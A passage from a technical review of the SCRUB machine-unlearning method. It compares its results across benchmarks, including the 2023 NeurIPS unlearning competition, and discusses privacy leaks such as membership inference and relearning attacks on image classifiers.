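*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) objects that researchers can observe many signs of difficulty only after a forgetting run, such as the number of forgetting steps and resistance to membership inference, which Rizwan and colleagues linked to persistent images. It instead computes a difficulty score beforehand from the model's internal mechanisms. The objection doesn't really apply to memorisation scores, which a developer can also compute in advance. Either kind of score could help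 sort images into groups, but neither directly determines when SCRUB should stop.

To check that averages were not misleading, Zhao and colleagues also counted how often forgetting and retrained models gave different predictions for the same example. They did not include SCRUB in this count. The rates were low and mostly rose with memorisation, which they took as support for the ToW score. But these rates can't refer to the forget set alone. On the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, the original model is always right and the retrained model is wrong 76.6% of the time, so they must disagree on at least that share, yet the reported rate is 7.3%. The count evidently includes many other images, which makes disagreements about the forgotten ones hard to see.

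### Entangled examples

The other property that Zhao and colleagues examined is entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget set and the retain set mix in the network's internal representation. They take the values in the layer before the output, $\phi_i$, for each image and calculate

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f - \mu\rVert^2\bigr)}$$

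where $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the means of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The score is high when each set is widely spread and their centres are close together. Pushing a forgotten image away from its class should then also push away retained images nearby.

All the methods did worse on the most entangled sets, but SCRUB's scores fell only slightly. Between the least and most entangled sets, its ToW score fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.84 to 0.78 on CIFAR-100, while random relabelling's score fell from 0.77 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10. SCRUB's min-steps probably explain much of the difference, since they repair the damage to retained neighbours.

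The experiment doesn't cleanly separate entanglement from memorisation, because on CIFAR-10 the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled. The least memorised images had a far higher entanglement score than any of these sets, yet SCRUB matched retraining on them almost perfectly. Memorisation therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle for SCRUB than entanglement.

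### Forget sets that resemble the remaining data

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on gradient ascent go wrong because they treat the forget and retain sets as independent. Its first result is that when the forget set is drawn uniformly at random from the training data, a retrained model's accuracies on the forget and test sets should be close. The same sampling bound that Yao used for language models limits the gap. With 1,000 forgotten images, the probability of a difference of five points or more is at most 1.3%, but with 100 images the bound places no limit on that probability.

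The bound shows only that a network made worse on a random forget set differs from a retrained one. It doesn't prove their conclusion that making the network worse on that set inevitably harms its test performance. When SCRUB raised the forget error on 100 CIFAR-10 images to 72%, far above the retrained model's, the test error hardly changed. The argument weakens the case for using plain SCRUB for privacy, but it supports SCRUB+R, which takes its target from unseen data for much the same reason.

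Their second result is more damaging to simple gradient ascent, because it describes cases where no stopping point helps. They analyse a linear classifier with an exponential loss and a penalty on large weights. The examples fall into groups, and each group depends on its own weight. If $s$ is the group's share of the loss and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, training minimises $s\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, which gives

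$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are to be forgotten, and one group has 95 examples, five of them in the forget set. Its share is 95/1,000 in the original training and 90/900 after retraining. Combined ascent and descent subtracts the average loss on the forget set from that on the retain set, so the share becomes 90/900 − 5/100. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the results are:

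| Training | Share $s$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.095 | 1.71 |
| Retrained | 0.100 | 1.75 |
| Ascent and descent | 0.050 | 1.33 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly because the group makes up more of the remaining data. Training with ascent and descent lowers it, so every step moves the model further from the retrained one, and the best saved copy is the original. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the share of forgotten examples in a group is no larger than in the whole dataset, and sometimes when it is larger. They find similar failures when the groups are only partly correlated.

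This result doesn't carry over directly to SCRUB. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues write that SCRUB faces similar challenges, but their main experiments test only gradient ascent, with and without descent. In the example, SCRUB's min-steps would pull the predictions back towards those of the original model, whose weight of 1.71 is close to the right answer. SCRUB also makes many more updates on the retain set than on the forget set. The result applies more closely to NegGrad+, although a $\beta$ close to 1 makes the subtracted part very small.

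When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues experimented with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, most runs either changed the network very little or ruined it. In a few runs of gradient ascent, the network seemed to forget ten random images. But a developer would have to compare every run with retrained models to find those few, which the researchers consider an unfair way of choosing settings. SCRUB+R avoids part of this problem because its rule for choosing a copy of the network needs no retrained model. It doesn't resolve their further concern that each example may need its own stopping value.

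A last example shows that training on the retain set afterwards can't always repair the damage. A network with two weights has to separate 14 points at four positions: five negative points, four positive, one negative and four positive. The original network misclassifies only the single negative point. Two of the last four positive points are then to be forgotten. Retraining without them gives the same solution, with 11 of 12 right. Under ascent and descent, the two forgotten points cancel the effect of the two that remain at that position. The network then settles on a solution that fits the single negative point but misclassifies the two remaining positive points, leaving 10 of 12 right. This solution is a local minimum of the ordinary loss, so further training on the retain set doesn't change it.

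SCRUB could get stuck in the same way if a max-step moved the weights far enough, and more min-steps would not fix this. Its retain error was close to zero in most of the 2023 experiments, so this is probably uncommon with careful settings. When it happens, rewinding could help, because a copy saved in an earlier round may still be near the original solution.

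## SCRUB compared with other methods, from the 2023 competition to 2026

A comparison of forgetting methods should look at each deleted example separately, because a network can match the right average and still expose individual people. The competition that Triantafillou and colleagues organised at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 did this. Most later benchmarks use averages again, but they cover more datasets and kinds of network. SCRUB's results in these benchmarks range from close to those of retraining to hardly any forgetting, and much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers chose its settings.

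### The competition

The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. It labelled 99.0% of the training images and 96.4% of the test images correctly. They then put about 2% of the training images into the forget set, keeping each person's photographs together, as they would be in a real deletion request.

The contest ran for eleven weeks on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and 1,121 teams took part. They submitted code without seeing the photographs or the networks. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times and allowed eight hours in total, or about 56 seconds per run.

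The score is based on a definition that resembles differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person's data. Both forgetting and retraining involve chance, so each produces a distribution of networks. A method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible networks,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained network in } R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{forgotten network in } R] + \delta$$

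and the same holds with the two networks swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is negligible, no outcome is more than about twice as likely under one procedure as under the other.

Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ exactly for a method like SCRUB, so the organisers estimated it with attacks. For each deleted photograph, they recorded the logit of the correct class in hundreds of networks put through the forgetting method and hundreds of retrained ones. The simplest attack sets a threshold on this value and classifies every network on one side as "forgotten". Another uses two thresholds, which works better when one distribution is much narrower than the other.

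Let FPR be the share of retrained networks that an attack wrongly calls forgotten, and FNR the share of forgotten networks that it misses. Its estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

The organisers tried many thresholds for each photograph and kept the highest estimate. Suppose one threshold has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%. With $\delta$ close to zero, the two logarithms are $\ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10$ and $\ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95$, so the estimate is 1.95. A stricter threshold has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 60%. Its estimate is $\ln(0.4/0.02) = 3.00$, which is higher because the attack is nearly always right when it classifies a network as forgotten. The photograph's $\varepsilon$ is therefore 3.00.

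A photograph gets full marks if its $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, and each further 0.5 halves the marks. The example, at just under 3, gets 1/32 of full marks. The forgetting score $\mathcal{F}$ is the average over all deleted photographs, and the final score also takes accuracy into account:

$$\text{final score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

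On this scale, a method gains little by helping the people who are most exposed. Lowering a photograph's $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 3 gains less than 2% of full marks, while lowering it from 1 to 0.4 gains 75%. A method can therefore score well and still leave a minority easy to identify. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the worst photograph's $\varepsilon$ instead, but many methods had similar worst cases, so this would hardly have distinguished them.

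### SCRUB against the winning entries

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with SCRUB, NegGrad+ and other published methods. Several entries beat the published methods on both the forgetting score and the final score. SCRUB maintained high retain and test accuracy but had a low forgetting score.

Most of the entries first damage the network and then repair it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score resets 99% of the weights, and its score also fell the most when adjusted for accuracy. The overall winner is more like SCRUB. It starts by pushing the predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all classes. It then alternates for eight rounds between gradient ascent, using a loss that compares forgotten with retained images, and ordinary training on the retain set. Alternating passes alone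 therefore don't explain SCRUB's low score.

The comparison favoured the entries, because the teams had spent weeks improving this score. The organisers had kept the details of their attacks secret, but every team could see its score on a public leaderboard. To offset this advantage, Triantafillou and colleagues also chose the settings of the published methods by the final score. For SCRUB they tried 27 combinations of learning rate, number of rounds and number of max-steps. They scored each combination ten times on 512 networks, about 138,000 runs of SCRUB in total. No developer would tune SCRUB this way, and doing so also requires hundreds of retrained networks.

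The best setting for SCRUB was a single round with one max-step, the smallest number in the search. For NegGrad+ it was a $\beta$ of 0.99999, the highest value tried. With 2% of the images to forget, this $\beta$ gives each forgotten image about 1/2,000 of the weight of a retained one, so NegGrad+ was practically the same as further training on the retain set. Both settings were at the gentle end of the search, so even gentler ones might have scored higher.

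Triantafillou and colleagues appear to have used SCRUB without rewinding. Rewinding would have made no difference with the chosen setting, because a run of one round leaves only one copy of the model to choose from.

### A small accuracy gap is a poor guide

The competition also tested the idea behind rewinding. Researchers often judge forgetting by the accuracy gap, the difference between a model's average accuracy on the forget set and the retrained model's. This gap equals the difference in forget error, which SCRUB+R tries to reduce. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores, and concluded that the gap is not a good substitute for the score.

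The ten-image example from the discussion of stopping points, where the gap is almost zero, shows how far the two can diverge. The attacker again calls a network forgotten if it gets an easy image wrong or a hard image right:

| Image | FPR | FNR | $\hat\varepsilon$ | Share of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 70% | $\ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71$ | 1/32 |
| Hard | 5% | 30% | $\ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64$ | 1/32 |

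The method would get about 3% of the maximum score despite an almost perfect average. An attacker who also used the network's confidence could only lower the score.

A large gap is still a bad sign. Further training on the retain set gave a forget error of 6.4%, against 14.4% for the retrained model, and had the lowest forgetting score. Rewinding can correct a large gap when SCRUB has overshot. But if SCRUB+R hits its target, the developer learns little about how well the individual photographs are protected.

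Some photographs had a high $\varepsilon$ under all twelve methods in this analysis, and others under only some of them. The photographs that were hardest to forget were mostly different for the two entries with the best forgetting scores, so the difficulty depends partly on the method.

Triantafillou and colleagues then tested the methods on a dataset of the same size, made up of handwritten letters and digits, with 467 images to forget. Some of the top entries still beat the published methods, but others no longer did. None of the 27 combinations of settings tried for the competition's winner worked well on the new data. SCRUB's best settings changed to two rounds and twice the learning rate. Settings that suit one dataset may therefore fail on another, both for SCRUB and for other methods.

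### Deep Unlearn, 2024

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on five image datasets. It used a ResNet-18 on all five and also, on four of them, TinyViT, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each method had to forget a random tenth of the training images, between 1,613 and 5,100 depending on the dataset.

They searched 300 combinations of settings for every method in each experiment. A setting did well if the network's accuracy on the retain, forget and validation sets was close to the retrained model's and a population attack did no better than chance. Cadet and colleagues describe SCRUB without rewinding, but this search had a similar aim, and it used the retrained model's actual forget error instead of an estimate. These are SCRUB's errors, averaged over ten networks:

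| Dataset and network | Forget error: SCRUB | Retrained | Retain error: SCRUB | Test error: SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 15% | 13% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 50% | 45% | 3% | 47% | 45% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), ResNet-18 | 7% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| UTKFace (faces by age), ResNet-18 | 24% | 25% | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyViT | 16% | 11% | 0% | 16% | 12% |
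| CIFAR-100, TinyViT | 36% | 40% | 23% | 43% | 40% |
| FashionMNIST, TinyViT | 5% | 7% | 4% | 9% | 8% |

The retrained models had 0% retain error throughout. SCRUB's forget error stayed within five points of the target, and the population attack was at most 53% accurate. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and the easiest of the five, SCRUB matched retraining for TinyViT but failed to produce a full set of usable ResNet-18 networks.

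On the face dataset, SCRUB's forget error was within one point of the target, but the network had become worse at recognising ages in general and mislabelled a fifth of the images it was supposed to remember. A developer who followed the rewinding rule alone would accept this network, because the rule compares only the errors on the forget set and the reference set. The search may have encouraged this result, because Cadet and colleagues gave the attack three times the weight of each accuracy gap. Losing 20 points of retain accuracy added only 0.07 to the penalty, while leaving the original network unchanged would have added about 0.4 for the attack alone.

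SCRUB ranks sixth on both of the paper's main measures, but tied methods share a rank, so ten methods are above it on closeness to the retrained model's accuracy and eleven on resistance to the population attack. SCRUB was also slower than in the 2023 experiments. With ResNet-18 it was 2.6 to 5.6 times as fast as retraining, and on three of the four datasets it would have exceeded the competition's time limit.

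Two competition entries did best overall. One resets the weights that respond least to a mixture of gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set, then trains on the retain set. The other transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, swapping their rows and columns, then trains on the retain set. It placed fifth in the competition, but Triantafillou and colleagues had left it out because they couldn't reproduce it. Both entries also resisted U-LiRA on CIFAR-10.

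Further training on the retain set, without first damaging the model, tied for first place on accuracy. Its forget error on CIFAR-10 was 16%, close to the retrained model's 13%. In Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments, the same method had left the forget error at 0%. Their forget set was different, with only 100 images of one class, but the thorough hyperparameter search probably explains much of the change. Some of SCRUB's early lead over this baseline may therefore be due to the baseline having had little tuning.

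### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

SCRUB has remained a common baseline. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, includes it in tests of random, class and adversarial deletion. But results from different papers can disagree sharply, even on what looks like the same task.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18. In a second experiment they removed 100 images of one class. The table gives the distance between each method's forget accuracy and the retrained model's, in percentage points:

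| Method | Random 10% | 100 images of one class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18.77 | 23.33 |
| CF-k | 18.01 | 21.84 |
| SCRUB | 18.85 | 27.55 |
| RELOAD | 0.30 | 3.44 |

SCRUB was almost 19 points from retraining on the random tenth, while Cadet and colleagues had brought it within five points. The original networks may have differed, but SCRUB's figure is also within a point of that of CF-k, which barely changes the weights, so this version of SCRUB most likely forgot hardly anything.

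Results on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. When Cadet and colleagues used SCRUB to make a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of its training data, its forget error was two points higher than the retrained model's. In the GSUO experiment described earlier, which used the same dataset, architecture and share of forgotten data, it was eight points lower.

RELOAD, the method that Newatia and colleagues propose, deals with a practical problem that SCRUB can't avoid. SCRUB needs the deleted photographs for every max-step, and SCRUB+R needs them again to measure the forget error, so a company has to keep them until it has finished. With RELOAD, the company saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set when training ends, and can then delete a photograph as soon as the person asks. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, subtracting the gradient on the retain set leaves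 the gradient on the forget set:

$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

RELOAD takes one ascent step in this direction, resets the weights it identifies as most closely tied to the forget set, and then trains on the retain set.

The benefit of the max-steps is unclear for tabular data. In a test of different settings, *RULER* reports that SCRUB and further training on the retain set gave nearly identical results on several datasets, so the max-steps apparently changed very little there.

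*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) measured the accuracy of a membership inference attack after each pass of SCRUB. On shopping and hospital records, the attack became more accurate as forgetting continued. On a set of faces labelled by age, its accuracy jumped up and down. These results support saving copies of the network during forgetting and rewinding to one of them. But rewinding selects the copy by its forget error, and that copy may not be the one that best resists the attack.

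Rewinding would probably have changed little in the other comparisons. Where Cadet and colleagues had tuned SCRUB well, its forget error was already near the target, and its remaining weakness was worse performance on the retain set. Rewinding could hardly have helped where SCRUB forgot too little, as in the GSUO experiment.

Choosing settings is therefore the bigger problem, and the researchers who tuned SCRUB most carefully all used a retrained model. Naderloui and colleagues tried up to 432 combinations of settings for each forgetting task to find one with accuracy close to the retrained model's, and they admit that this could be difficult in practice. SCRUB+R doesn't need a retrained model to decide when to stop, but the developer still needs another way to choose the learning rate, the batch sizes and the number of max-steps.

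### Transformers and language models

SCRUB works on vision transformers, but with mixed results. In experiments with TinyViT by Cadet and colleagues, it kept the retain error at 0% on CIFAR-10 but raised it to 23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3% for ResNet-18.

The experiments of Sun and colleagues included a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. The table gives their estimates of the share of forgotten images that resemble unseen ones inside the network:

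| Network | Share of images forgotten | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5% | 62% | 92% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 66% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 69% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 63% | 92% |

The type of network made no consistent difference here. Measures that use only a network's outputs can miss traces of the forgotten data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of SCRUB networks, and it still recognised 75% of a class that the networks never labelled correctly.

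There is little evidence on how well SCRUB works on language models. Pawelczyk and colleagues used GPT-2 in their poisoning tests, but only to classify film reviews. Hayes and colleagues left SCRUB out of their tests on generated text, and Newatia and colleagues included it in their image experiments but not in their language experiments.

In principle, SCRUB's loss would work for a language model, which also produces a probability for each possible next token. But most tokens in a deleted text are ordinary words that the model should still predict. A max-step would push the model away from these predictions too, and the min-steps would have to restore them. For a large language model, a min-step over the whole retain set could also mean repeating much of the original training, so the developer would have to use a small sample instead. RELOAD uses such a sample. On the seven-billion-weight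 Llama 2 model, it used less than 0.025% of the retained data and took eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The method most similar to SCRUB in those language experiments combines two losses, subtracting the loss on the forget set from the loss on the retain set, much as NegGrad+ does. The model had to forget 1% of a group of invented authors. Newatia and colleagues compared its outputs with a retrained model's using a statistical test, in which a value below 0.05 means that the two are distinguishable. The original model scored 0.003, gradient ascent 0.007, the combined-loss method 0.014 and RELOAD 0.40, so the combined-loss method had made little progress towards matching the retrained model. SCRUB might do better, since it has a teacher and makes separate passes over the two sets, but its results on images can't establish this for generated text.

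## Leaks that forget error does not measure

Forget error depends only on the current network's answers for the deleted examples, so it misses three leaks that a better stopping point would not fix. The network may still keep what it learned from those examples in its internal layers. Forgetting can expose people whose data stay in the training set. An attacker who saved the old network's answers can also compare them with the new ones.

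### What the internal features still contain

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes a score for each class from them:

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

$\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, and each row of $W$ belongs to one class. A linear probe tests the features separately by freezing them, training a new last layer on the whole dataset, including the forget set, and measuring how often this layer recognises unseen images of the forgotten class. The nearest-class-centre test averages the features of each class and assigns every image to the class with the closest average.

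A small example shows why these tests can disagree with the forget error. Suppose a network has two features and three classes, whose images lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In the original network, each row of $W$ equals the position of its class. To make the network forget the first class, the developer changes only that class's row, from (1, 0) to (−1, 0):

| Image | Scores before | Scores after |
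|---|---|---|
| Forgotten class | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Second class | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1, −0.5) |
| Third class | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) |

The network now gets every image of the first class wrong and all the others right. But the images' features have not changed, so both tests would still recognise the forgotten class perfectly. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proves that gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set reverses the row in this way if the classes form such a symmetrical pattern and the features stay fixed.

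Something similar works in real networks. When the researchers let SCRUB change only the last layer of a ResNet-18, the network's test accuracy was 0% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93.1% on the other classes. Letting SCRUB change all layers also gave 0% on the forgotten class but only 91.4% on the others, so the version that left the original features untouched did better by output accuracy.

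When SCRUB changes all layers, it does alter the features. On the original CIFAR-10 network, a linear probe recognises 94.0% of the class. The 75% that it recognises after SCRUB, mentioned earlier, looks like a serious failure until one tests a retrained model in the same way:

| Forgotten classes | Linear probe: SCRUB | Linear probe: retrained | Nearest centre: SCRUB | Nearest centre: retrained |
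|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 74.8% | 77.4% | 55.3% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three | 78.2% | 67.3% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100, one | 72.4% | 85.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 66.9% | 60.9% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one | 56.0% | 46.4% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, twenty | 56.9% | 30.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |

A model retrained without cats still learns features from dogs and horses that help separate cats from ships. The probe then learns to recognise cats from thousands of labelled examples. High probe accuracy therefore mainly shows that the features are useful, and only accuracy above the retrained model's suggests that something remains from the forget set.

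When SCRUB forgets a single class, this excess is small or inconsistent. It is much clearer when SCRUB forgets several classes, where the probe scores 6 to 27 points higher on SCRUB's features. Other methods changed the features less. After random relabelling or SalUn had removed one CIFAR-10 class, the probe still recognised more than 92% of its images.

A developer can prevent the shortcut through the last layer by tying that layer's weights to the features. The method in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* recomputes each row of $W$ from the average features of its class at the start of every pass and then freezes it, so the model can forget a class only by changing its features. When SCRUB was used to forget one CIFAR-10 class, this method lowered the probe's accuracy to 60.7%. Accuracy on the other classes was 1.5 points below the original model's, and the method needs one extra run of the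 network over the data in each pass.

The larger problem is that the network itself still labelled 33.8% of the forgotten class correctly, while a retrained model labels none of it correctly. It is also unclear whether features worse than a retrained model's are desirable, since unusually poor features for one class might reveal that the class was removed.

### How easily a forgotten class returns

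A probe needs the forgotten images and their labels. Relearning attacks ask how much an attacker can restore with less. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested one that uses no images at all. The attacker has the network's weights and knows which class it forgot, then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the last layer classify them.
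2. For each remaining class, keep the vectors that the network assigns to it with the most confidence and those it assigns with the least.
3. Relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on both groups.

The least confident vectors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the region of the forgotten class may have been. Even if they don't resemble real images of that class, each training step raises the class's score on real images too, as long as the vectors' average points in roughly the same direction as the average of the real features.

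Dehghani and colleagues compared this attack with one from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), which rebuilds the class's row in the last layer from the features of a few real images (five here). The table shows the share of the forgotten class's images that a ResNet-18 recognised after each attack, averaged over ten choices of class. Before the attacks, the figure was at most 1%.

| Dataset | No images: SCRUB | No images: retrained | Five images: SCRUB | Five images: retrained |
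|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 32.7% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 46.7% | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35.8% | 39.4% | 59.2% | 4.2% |

SCRUB was no easier to reverse than retraining on CIFAR-10, but it was clearly easier to reverse on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, the result depended on the attack. The attack without images also lowered accuracy on the other classes, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on the other two datasets.

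Dehghani and colleagues summarise each attack in a relearning score,

$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

where $R_f$ is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class and $R_r$ is one minus the loss of accuracy on the others. They then subtract the retrained model's score for the same class and report the largest difference among the ten classes. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the method leaves nothing behind. On Tiny ImageNet, SCRUB's largest difference was 0.28 although the attack without images recovered less on average than from the retrained model, so the averages are a better guide.

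Several other methods were far easier to reverse. On CIFAR-10, the attack without images raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 1% to 96% after Bad-T, and from 0% to 95% after a newer method called DELETE. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* reports that DELETE also failed on faces, where the attack with a few real images made the network base its answers on the person's eyes, nose and mouth again.

Language models can also relearn what they were trained to forget. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights answered no questions about a set of facts correctly after it was trained to forget them. Fine-tuning it on 10% or 30% of those facts restored much of its knowledge of the rest. In most of the models tested, even harmless further training restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

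But unlearned models don't always relearn quickly. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an unlearning method for models that handle images and text. After an unlearned model was trained on 20% of the forgotten visual data, its accuracy on questions about the forgotten content rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

All these results concern whole classes or bodies of knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues, cited by Dehghani and colleagues, looked at individual examples, which is closer to a deletion request. They found that further training on the retain set alone could reverse the forgetting in image classifiers. SCRUB may share this weakness, since its forget error drops again when the max-steps end too early. A company that keeps training its network after a deletion should therefore measure the forget error again, which requires keeping the deleted photographs.

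Withholding the weights is the simplest protection against attackers, because both attacks on image classifiers need the last layer and its inputs, but a company that wants to publish its network can't do this. Deleting the forgotten class's row from the last layer before publication doesn't help much, since Dehghani and colleagues found that their attack still worked without it. Spotter, the defence proposed in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, scatters the features of the forgotten class so that they no longer form a group. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Spotter reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and accuracy on the other classes from 55.75% to 55.00%.

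### The people who stay

Forgetting one person's photographs can make other people's photographs easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues applied U-LiRA to dog images in the retain set and compared each image's membership probability before and after forgetting. The probability rose for more than half of these images after SCRUB and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+.

They suspect overfitting, since both methods train further on the retain set, which SCRUB does in its min-steps. Suppose the original network gives a retained photograph's class a probability of 0.90, while networks that never saw the photograph give it 0.73. On LiRA's logit scale these values are 2.2 and 1.0. If both logits vary with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker can tell the two cases apart 73% of the time. With $\alpha$ equal to $\gamma$, the min-steps pull the probability towards 0.95, a logit of 2.9.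 If the logit for unseen photographs stays at 1.0, the attacker is right 83% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues consider it too simple to say that anyone who worries about this can ask for deletion too. Each round of deletion requests could also create reasons for the next. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues described a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the training examples that were easiest to identify and retraining exposed other examples that had been safe.

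*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* looked for the same effect with a population attack on ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the share of retained images that the attack correctly identified as training data:

| Dataset | Before SCRUB | After SCRUB | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 80.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.3% | 86.9% | 82.0% | 92.7% |
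| Tiny ImageNet | 70.9% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 86.4% |

By these figures, retraining exposes the remaining people at least as much as SCRUB does, so min-steps can't be the only cause. The paper's explanation is that the network can fit the remaining images more closely once the deleted ones no longer influence the weights.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The table reports only hits, and an attack that labels more images as training data scores more hits even if it also raises more false alarms. The increase after retraining is also surprisingly large if the forget set was small, because the same training recipe on slightly less data should produce a very similar network. Another table in the same paper gives figures for retraining that are two to three points lower. The result of Hayes and colleagues is more convincing because each membership probability is based on a comparison with networks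 that were never trained on the image.

Hayes and colleagues suggest training on the retain set with differential privacy, so that forgetting doesn't expose it further. The developer limits how much any one example can change the weights in each update and adds random noise. This would make the min-steps' repairs less precise, and it can't undo what the original training already leaked.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero might be a simpler remedy. In the example above, the min-steps would then train the network toward the teacher's 0.90 instead of 0.95. But the network would lose the small protection that the cross-entropy term gives its other predictions.

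### Comparing the model before and after

The comparison with retraining concerns only the new network. An attacker who also queried the old network has more to go on. Suppose the two networks give these probabilities to the correct class for three equally difficult photographs:

| Photograph | Original model | Retrained model | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
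| Retained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| Never seen | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The retrained model treats the deleted photograph exactly like the unseen one, so forgetting is perfect by the usual standard. But an attacker who compares the model's outputs before and after deletion sees that only the deleted photograph's probability has dropped, and learns that it was in the training data and that somebody had it removed. Chen and colleagues built the first attack of this kind in 2021, training a classifier on the outputs of both versions to detect removed examples.

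The size of the drop depends on how strongly the network had memorised the photograph. A retrained model recognises a typical picture of a dog with almost the same confidence, so the attacker has little to detect.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* extends the attack to all three groups. Its classifier uses either the two probabilities or their difference and sum. The difference picks out deleted images, and the sum separates retained images from unseen ones. The attacker trains the classifier using a pair of shadow models and needs no access to the weights. The table gives the F1 score for deleted images, which combines the share of deleted images that the attack finds with the share of its "deleted" labels that are correct. Random guessing among three equal groups would score 33%.

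| Dataset | SCRUB | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 79.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.9% | 91.2% |

Retraining exposed the deleted images more than SCRUB did, probably because SCRUB forgot less and so changed their probabilities less. No stopping rule can minimize what every attacker learns, because an attacker with only the new network learns least when forgetting is complete, while an attacker with both the old and new networks learns least when nothing changes. Rewinding can still help against both attackers when SCRUB has forgotten too much, because the deleted images' probabilities have then dropped further than they would after retraining.

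The scores are based on equal numbers of deleted, retained and unseen images, which favours the attacker. If the attack on SCRUB for Tiny ImageNet finds 86% of the deleted images, and 86% of the images it flags were in fact deleted, then it wrongly flags 7% of the other images. At that error rate, if only 1% of the images had been deleted, only 11% of the flagged images would be deleted ones. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the attacker already suspects a particular person of having asked for deletion than when the attacker is searching a large collection.

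The paper also tested defences, using a small convolutional network and retraining on CIFAR-10:

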